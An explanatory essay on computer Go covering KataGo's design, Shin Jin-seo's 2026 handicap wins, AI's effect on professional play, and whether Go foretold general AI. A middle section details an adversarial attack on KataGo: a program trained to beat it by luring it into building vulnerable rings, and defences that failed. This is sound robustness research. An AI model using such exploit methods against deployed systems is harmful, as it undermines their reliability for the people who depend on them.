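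Wu also trained KataGo to predict the final score and who will own each point, which gives the network more to learn from each game than the result alone. A loss doesn't identify which part of the board was responsible, but with ownership predictions, a mistake about one corner leads to a correction for that corner. In effect, this trains the network to work out which groups are dead, the task at which the classical programs failed. Wu also gave the network's local filters a summary of the whole board, which helps with ko fights, where a threat far away can matter.

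To see what each change contributed, Wu removed them one at a time in two-day training runs.

| Part removed | Increase in training needed for the same strength | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | 1.65 times | Yes |
| Summary of the whole board | 1.60 times | No |
| Hand-written inputs, such as ladders, and endgame shortcuts | 1.55 times | Yes |
| Varying the length of search | 1.37 times | No |
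| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times | No |
| Extra exploration, with bad trial moves left out of training | 1.25 times | No |

The reductions in computation from the general changes multiply to a factor of about 3.6, and those from the Go-specific changes to about 2.6. AlphaZero had shown that a program could do without Go knowledge, but in Wu's runs, training without it still took much more computation.

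ELF won all 20 of its games against four of the top 30 professionals, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). KataGo later beat ELF in 239 of 400 games when both ran 1,600 simulations a move. By the time of Wang and colleagues' experiments, KataGo's networks had trained for nearly 30 times as long as in Wu's original run.

### Two stones in Seoul

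The Korea Baduk Association (baduk is the Korean name for Go) organised the 2026 match to mark ten years since AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Shin chose the handicap himself. At a media day described by Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he said that people cannot beat AI in an even game, but that three stones would give him the advantage. *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다* (류, 2026) reports that in practice against a program of similar strength, before the organisers approached him, he had never won with two stones and never lost with three. He put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight, and at 60 to 70% or more if it stayed close until the endgame.

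Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move. It had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The Go server Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 cards, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

With two handicap stones, Shin started 18.5 points ahead and had a 99% chance of winning, according to AI analysis. Programs learn such percentages by playing against themselves, so the 99% is the chance that a player as strong as KataGo would win from Shin's position. The Korea Times reports that many experts thought even one win for Shin would be a success.

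| Game | Moves | Result | Points KataGo gained on the 18.5-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned, 28.8 points behind | 47.3 |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusually distant approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought the move lost about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. He later tried to split two white groups on the lower side and centre, and the estimate swung in White's favour for the first time. KataGo then captured five black stones in the lower right. Shin resigned with almost two hours left on his clock.

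Two days later Shin steered the game into a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves, one of the long patterns professionals have learned from AI. Korea JoongAng Daily explains that it settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to complicate the game. Shin had planned to avoid fights, but when he saw that he had time to spare, he cut a large white group in two and came out ahead. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that his estimated chance of winning fell to 89% at one point.

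The deciding game was calmer. Shin knowingly took a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple and built a large territory from the top side towards the centre. His estimated chance of winning never dropped below 95%.

He told reporters that he still wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap, and that his win didn't compare with Lee's single victory on even terms.

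### How far ahead the programs are

Two stones offset a difference of one and a half ranks. By the European rating formula, a player who wins two games in three with that handicap has about half a rank to spare, which would make KataGo one stone stronger than Shin. His practice record suggests a gap of one and a half to two and a half stones. A gap of somewhat under two stones fits both estimates reasonably well.

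The match result alone is consistent with a much wider range. A player with only a 14% chance in each game would win at least two out of three about one time in 20, and a player with a 98% chance would lose at least one game about as often. By the same formula, KataGo could be anywhere from 2.8 stones stronger than Shin to 1.3 stones weaker. Shin's view from practice that an even game is unwinnable rules out the lower end.

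The figure also depends on the conditions of the games. KataGo would have been stronger with more time or better hardware, while Shin had spent months studying it. Handicap games may not suit the program. Shin noticed that it takes no desperate risks when it is behind, whereas a professional who gives stones to a weaker player sets traps. KataGo's search assumes good replies, so it gives little weight to moves that work only if the opponent makes a mistake.

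Shin is also an exceptional opponent. KataGo had often beaten professionals who took three or four stones, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. Analysts mentioned in The Korea Times thought six stones might be necessary, which is hard to reconcile with Shin's unbeaten record at three.

The best programs of 2005 were perhaps 19 stones weaker than the very best players, so programs have gained roughly 20 stones on top players in 21 years. Most of that gain came before 2018, since AlphaGo was already about one stone stronger than Lee in March 2016. Later programs beat earlier ones easily, but their progress has added only about a stone to the measured gap. Programs may have little room left to improve if perfect play is about three ranks above the top professionals, as traditionally guessed. The professionals have also improved. Park Jung-sang,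 a 9 dan who commentated on the match, said that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap.

### What professionals learned from the programs

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the largest study of this improvement. (Minkyu Shin is a marketing researcher, not the player.) It examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI. For each move, KataGo generated 10,000 continuations, and the researchers compared the player's estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. The smaller the difference, the higher the move's quality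 score.

The average quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's win and the release of strong programs in 2017. The researchers also found the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in their records. That move should come later as the records grow, and for decades it did, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier.

These new moves also improved, by 1.11 points compared with 0.60 for other moves. Adjusted for the player and the stage of the game, they scored 0.61 points lower than other moves before the change and 0.09 lower after it.

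Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved human play partly by encouraging players to explore. The figures support this only weakly, because each game has one such move among the 60, and its extra improvement of 0.51 adds less than 0.01 to the average gain. Exploration could still help indirectly, for instance if players try new ideas at home and then understand the resulting positions better, but the regression doesn't test that.

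The study provides more convincing evidence that players did not merely memorise the computer's moves. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although by move 21 about 99% of games have reached a position that nobody in the records had played before. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

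These scores may overstate the improvement, because KataGo produces them and professionals train with KataGo and similar programs. If professionals adopted moves that the programs favor but that are only as good as the alternatives, their scores would rise without their play improving. KataGo is so much stronger than people that this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the scores can't be converted into handicap stones, so they don't confirm Park's estimate.

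There is better evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a natural experiment in which Korean players doing army service, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did. It also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of play began to rise only when a free program became available in early 2017, and that younger players gained most. To improve, players apparently needed a program they could use to analyze their own games, as watching AlphaGo win was not enough.

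*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports a less dramatic effect of AI on openings. In 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, AI caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance in players' choice of opening moves. Variety has recently declined, as many small circles of players have merged into a few large ones. This doesn't contradict the other study, because Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves, and players can begin in the same corners as everyone else and still try something new at move eight.

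The evidence fits Shin Jin-seo's view that human openings have clearly advanced since AI arrived, but that fighting in the middle game still depends on a player's own creativity and judgement.

### How an amateur can give KataGo nine stones

Wang and colleagues looked for KataGo's weaknesses by training another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary learned from their games. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

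Their first adversary won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early under computer rules that don't remove dead stones at the end of the game. A simple restriction on passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the restricted version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It found a real weakness in KataGo's play.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring and often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at only 64 simulations a move. Even with ten million, which would take over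 an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a bad player and loses to amateurs. Elo ratings cannot describe this circle, because they work only if the stronger of two players also does better against everyone else.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, and won even after giving it nine stones. Other people have since used the same trick to beat several strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

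Nobody knows exactly why the networks misjudge rings. A network learns from its training games to judge whether a large group is safe by combining information from many parts of the board. A shortcut that works for ordinary groups can go uncorrected through millions of games if rings in danger are rare. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the ring or left it open. The network's internal activity was similar up to its 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few places in the 26th. Extra training on rings changed the same places, so the fault seems to lie in a specific part of the calculation.

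Search doesn't reliably correct the mistake because it uses the same network. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine moves that would save it, and scores the positions it reaches too favourably. Longer search helps only when it reaches positions close enough to the capture.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with threatened rings. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 test games to a new network that ran just 32 simulations a move. But after more training, the adversary won again with a slightly different ring.

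Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, but not the next one.

| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Games lost to the latest ring attack |
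|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Experimental version after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The repairs made attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched for longer. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the nine-round version, still won 81% of its games against that version at 512 simulations.

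The researchers also replaced KataGo's network of local filters with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer also lost to ring attacks, so local filters are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose a mistake both sides make.

"Superhuman" is therefore accurate for KataGo's usual results but not for its worst ones. It beats professionals who play it much as they would play a person, and Shin's two wins came from protecting a lead and did not involve a ring. Shin's results suggest that KataGo is one or two stones stronger than the best player in the world, while Pelrine's nine-stone win suggests that it is at least eight ranks weaker than a good amateur. Handtalk's results in the 1990s also depended heavily on how well the opponent knew the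 program.

KataGo plays far better than Handtalk, and finding its weakness took a large computation rather than a patient opponent, but people can easily understand the weakness once it is found. Tseng and colleagues note that novices can quickly learn to defend against the trick, and that changing the shape of the ring makes this little harder for them. By May 2024 KataGo had trained on such positions for well over a year, yet a differently shaped ring still beat it.

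## Whether Go foretold general AI, judged from 2026

AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol was a better guide to how AI would improve than to how it would become general. Ten years later, a single AI model can write software, prove theorems and play through a video game. Such models get their breadth mainly from training on text, a method that owes almost nothing to work on Go. They get better at hard problems partly by practising on tasks with checkable answers, much as AlphaGo did.

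### What later systems took from AlphaGo

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. This DeepMind program combines language models with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prove mathematical statements in a formal language. Formal proof suits the method because, as in a board game, the rules are exact, progress is made one move at a time, and a computer can check whether the proof is complete. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

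AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, used much less of AlphaGo's method. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already measured, without self-play or tree search. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, says the connection is that AlphaGo's success in an enormous space of possible games suggested AI could also help with the complexity of the physical world. That confidence may have mattered a great deal inside DeepMind, but a team with no interest in Go could have used AlphaFold 2's technique.

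Language models that reason at length before answering also use reinforcement learning. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, describe a widely used version called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each one a reward r. Each answer then gets a score

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem, of which two are correct (r = 1) and six are wrong (r = 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the correct answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. Training makes the words of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to A. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer has the same reward and the model learns nothing. Trainers therefore need problems that the model solves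 only some of the time. AlphaGo's self-play provided the right level of difficulty automatically, because the opponent was always about as strong as the program.

This is close to AlphaGo's second stage of training, in which moves became more probable after a win. It leaves out the tree search, which made learning much more efficient. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* explains that simple reinforcement learning has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) led to the right answer, while AlphaGo's search suggested a better action at every move. Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher, rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools. *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, a summary of the same conversation, says that tree search struggles with open-ended reasoning. Nobody can list every sensible next step in an argument the way a Go program can list every legal move.

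Reinforcement learning predates AlphaGo by decades. Michie's matchbox machine used it to learn noughts and crosses. Dean, who teaches AlphaGo in a course at Cornell, describes it in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) as built from fairly standard pieces. DeepMind's contribution was to make the pieces work together on a problem that most experts thought was years from a solution.

Hassabis claims a wider influence for AlphaGo. He says an approach inspired by it helped DeepMind's Gemini model reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. He also compares AlphaGo's search for moves with AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs and found a new way to multiply matrices. He has an interest in tracing his company's current products to its most famous success, and he doesn't specify which techniques Gemini uses. Still, all three systems clearly learn by trial and error from results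 that can be checked.

### Where the breadth came from

In 2017 most people expected general AI to come from training a program from scratch on harder and harder tasks, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He gives this account in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written discussion with Burry and colleagues. DeepMind and OpenAI used this approach to train programs to play the video games StarCraft and Dota 2. These programs were superhuman at the tasks they had practised, but they weren't general.

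The approach that worked was to train a network to predict huge collections of data, above all text written by people. Progress sped up after the transformer, a network design from 2017, made this training much more efficient and "scaling laws" let researchers predict how much a model would improve with more data and computation. To predict the next word in a legal opinion, a recipe or a piece of code, a network has to learn something about each subject, whereas a network trained by playing Go against itself learns only about Go.

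Clark's company sells language models, so his account suits its interests. But the account fits what the laboratories went on to build. It also complicates the idea that AlphaGo's success brought general AI closer by inspiring confidence, because some of that confidence went into a method that did not produce general systems.

The effect on funding is harder to trace. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the boom since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 largely to existing resources, including vast amounts of digital text and factories making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. It estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. AlphaGo may have won over some early investors, but most of this growth began six years after the Lee match and served a different kind of model.

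The two approaches have since come together. Developers are again training programs to act and pursue goals, as Clark points out, but now they start from a model that has already learned from text. The original AlphaGo was trained in a similar order, first by imitating people and then by trial and error, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In *The short age of dragon riders* (2026), an account of working with the newest models, the theoretical physicist Tilloy argues that a shortage of human text no longer limits progress, because models can improve by solving new problems with checkable answers. If so, AlphaGo's lesson that a program can surpass its human teachers has become more relevant since 2016, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers.

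### How well language models play Go

General language models still played Go poorly in the most recent published tests, though these don't cover the newest models. Ma and colleagues gave models 1,000 positions and counted an answer as correct if it was among the moves KataGo recommended, up to ten per position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 34.3%. A program that imitates 18 kyu players, who are near beginners, scored 67.4%.

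*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models on 600 life-and-death problems. In one version the model chose from four possible first moves, and in the other it had to find the move itself.

| System | Easy: four choices / open | Medium: four choices / open | Hard: four choices / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80% / 65% | 40% / 21% | 33% / 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% / 28% | 28% / 11% | 34% / 4% |
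| KataGo, 200 simulations | 97% / 49% | 75% / 46% | 58% / 43% |
| Tree search without a network, 200 playouts | 33% / 5% | 32% / 1% | 22% / 1% |

Guessing among four choices would score 25%, so Gemini did only slightly better than chance on the hard problems. It beat KataGo by 65% to 49% on the easy open-ended problems, but that probably doesn't mean it reads simple problems better. KataGo solved 97% of the same problems when it had to choose from four local moves. In the open-ended version it may often have chosen a move elsewhere on the board, which is sensible in a real game but counts as an error here. The four-choice scores are the fairer comparison, and KataGo leads in all of them.

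Bai and colleagues also found that better models identified the correct move early and kept analysing it, while weaker ones jumped between shallow checks of wrong moves. The policy network corrected the same weakness in Go programs. The test included no model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google has since released Gemini 4, so the best models of December 2026 may well score higher.

A language model can learn to play Go much better with special training. Ma and colleagues trained one called LoGos on 10 million positions with KataGo's analysis, mixed with reasoning examples from mathematics and programming. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding KataGo's first choice most and its other candidates less. LoGos scored 88.6% on their test, compared with 87.8% for a program that imitates 9 dan players, and they conclude that it plays at about professional level. The test alone can't establish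 this, because a program that imitates 18 kyu players scored only 20 points below the 9 dan one, although they are 26 ranks apart. A smaller version of LoGos kept its general abilities, scoring 93.2% on a standard set of mathematics problems, about the same as the ordinary version of the model it came from.

In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) gave this smaller version further training on Go terms and tested whether it could recognize atari, a move that leaves an enemy group with one liberty. Beginners learn this in their first lesson. The researchers built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the placement of one stone, so that the same move was atari in one and not in the other. The model answered both correctly in 14.6% of pairs, and answered "atari" both times in 58.1%. It did worse with larger groups, which recalls KataGo's trouble with large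 rings. The study covers one small model, and the extra training may have introduced some of the errors, but a program can evidently choose good moves without reliably counting liberties.

### Breadth without strength at Go

Language models have much of the breadth that AlphaGo lacked, but they do not have its skill at Go. Winning at Go is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for general ability.

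The same pattern appears in chess. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026), from July, reports that the best language model scored 0.915 on a measure of keeping track of a chess position, on which anyone who knows the rules scores about 1. Models still made illegal moves and played like novices. A different leaderboard, listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026), gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a chess rating of 1869 in April, which would be a good club player's rating on a human scale. Ratings from separate pools of players aren't comparable, so the models' true level is unclear, but even 1869 is far below the level of specialised programs.

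Yet in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed the puzzle game Portal, which no version of AlphaGo could have played at all. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the game paused while the model thought. The model still had to map three-dimensional rooms and solve puzzles in them, and nobody had built it for Portal.

Poor play at Go counts somewhat against the claim that these models learn as flexibly as people. The reasonably intelligent person Piet Hut described needed only a few months to become decent. LoGos needed 10 million positions, roughly as many as Lee Sedol had met in his 50,000 games, and each came with answers from a superhuman program. This objection is about how models learn, so it would still apply even if the next model beat every professional.

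A general model can also make up for its weakness at Go by writing a program to play it. Jang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that with language models writing the code, a few thousand dollars of rented computing could now do what had taken a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. Much of the saving comes from methods published since, such as KataGo's. In October, McPheeters (2026) tested this kind of ability in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* by giving models one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of games against three of the strongest human-written ones. An hour is a severe limit, so the result mostly shows that models can't yet match specialists' work that quickly.

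### The jump in programming ability

Yudkowsky suggested in 2016 that the next warning sign would be a sudden leap in AI's ability to program. AI can now program, but measurements show that this ability has grown quickly and fairly regularly, without a single leap.

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the horizon on its mostly software tasks at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours now. That is an average of one doubling every 4.2 months. METR estimates that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which would be tenfold growth in a year. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the latest figure comes from new and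 harder tasks.

AlphaGo's advance was more sudden than AI's improvement at programming, since it gained several stones in about a year after progress in computer Go had slowed. Anyone following METR's chart could have predicted the level AI programming reached in 2026. But researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected AI to write simple algorithms by about 2024, so a 27-hour task would surely have seemed very far off to many of them.

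Steady growth in ability can abruptly change what people use it for. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At METR's pace, the time horizon would have grown only about threefold in those six months. Similarly, a Go program whose rating climbs at a constant rate can seem to go suddenly from losing to winning. Someone waiting for a visible jump in ability may therefore miss the sign until its effects have begun.

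### Mathematics and AI research as the new markers

By late 2026 people were treating open problems in mathematics as a sign of approaching general AI, as they had once treated Go. The AI commentator Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

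The 2016 survey gives a reason to take such results more seriously than a win at Go. Its respondents expected AI to routinely produce proofs fit for top journals at about the same time as general AI arrived, and models did so more than 30 years early. General AI is near if the two do arrive close together, but it may not be if the respondents overestimated how much mathematics has in common with everything else, as Johnson did with Go in 1997.

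People have already made the mistake of equating success on an easier mathematical test with general AI. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with the well-known maths educator, Patel recalls asking him three years earlier whether an AI that won Olympiad gold wouldn't simply be general AI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right.

By November, Patel had moved to a different argument. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasons as follows:

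1. Models have become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
2. AI research consists largely of such problems, since laboratories mainly want to know which changes make training cheaper or models better.
3. AI will therefore take over AI research, and progress in every other field will follow quickly.

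Johnson argued directly from one skill to intelligence in general. Patel's argument has a middle step, designing better machines, which is the one activity that Good's intelligence explosion requires. It doesn't need mathematicians' skills to be general, and its middle step can be measured. Patel cites METR's finding, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI. Nobody could have made a similar measurement for Go, because AlphaGo helped build its successor only by playing games.

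The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. He points to the transformer, which he thinks researchers could have invented two years earlier by combining known ideas. Tilloy is otherwise as impressed as Patel, but finds that the best public models lack research taste and get stuck where a creative person would find a way out. AI research also faces a practical obstacle, because testing whether a training method works for the largest models may mean training one, whereas a computer can check a proof with little computation.

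The last step is again the weakest. Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if AI were close to learning as people do, laboratories wouldn't need to train it skill by skill on checkable tasks. He still holds that view. When a reader objected that it didn't match the reader's own daily experience of using AI at work, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that it was naive to think GPT-6 could automate all office work, because models still lack basic abilities to learn. But he is betting that AI researchers, helped or replaced by AI, will soon supply those abilities.

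Other forecasters have also moved closer. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence, like Patel's, is that AI already seems to be speeding up research at one laboratory.

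In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. By Bayes' rule, the explosion would favour Kokotajlo's view by at least 2.5 to 1, while its absence would favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1, since Erdil gives no explosion an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gives it less than 50%.

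Those ratios support a warning that Mowshowitz gave in *AI #194*. He thinks drastic change in 2027 is a real risk, but expects some people to treat a quiet year as proof that the forecasters were never worth listening to. If 2027 and 2028 are both quiet, Kokotajlo should lose some credibility, but not much more than a forecaster who gave the losing candidate a 60% chance.

### What AlphaGo's makers said ten years later

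The people who built AlphaGo mostly remember it as a hard problem solved, and few claim that the program itself was close to general intelligence. Thore Graepel called Go one of AI's great challenges in 2004 and later joined the AlphaGo team. ITPro's *'A definitive preview of the AI era'* quotes him from an anniversary podcast as saying that Go was "the perfect game to tackle at the time", because simple rules led to complex play and nobody expected a solution soon. Dean quotes a DeepMind engineer from the documentary about the match, who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and she basically agrees.

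In a statement published with Hassabis's essay, Lee Sedol called his match against AlphaGo "a definitive preview of the AI era" and proof that this era was not some distant future. On 9 March 2026, he made a Go-playing program with an AI agent in the Seoul hotel where the match had been played, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *'알파고 아버지'가 꼽은 전설의 수 '37수'…"알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃*.

Hassabis still thinks games reveal something broader. He told Fast Company Middle East that they are "a microcosm of something important in real life", which is almost Michie's phrase. He expects general AI to need AlphaGo's search and planning, combined with a model like Gemini that understands the physical world and with specialised tools such as AlphaFold. On that view, a general system does not need to play Go well itself if it can use a program that does. ENIKOS's *Google* (2026) reports that he took a new post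 as chief scientist in August to concentrate on general AI.

Hassabis's anniversary essay also proposes a harder test than winning at Go. He writes that Move 37 was a new idea within Go, but that true invention would mean creating a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go itself. This test would avoid a weakness of the old one, because no program could pass it by practising for a score. The lack of a score would also make it very hard to judge. A computer can check that a new game has consistent rules and that stronger players beat weaker ones, but people would need years of play to find out whether it was worth studying.
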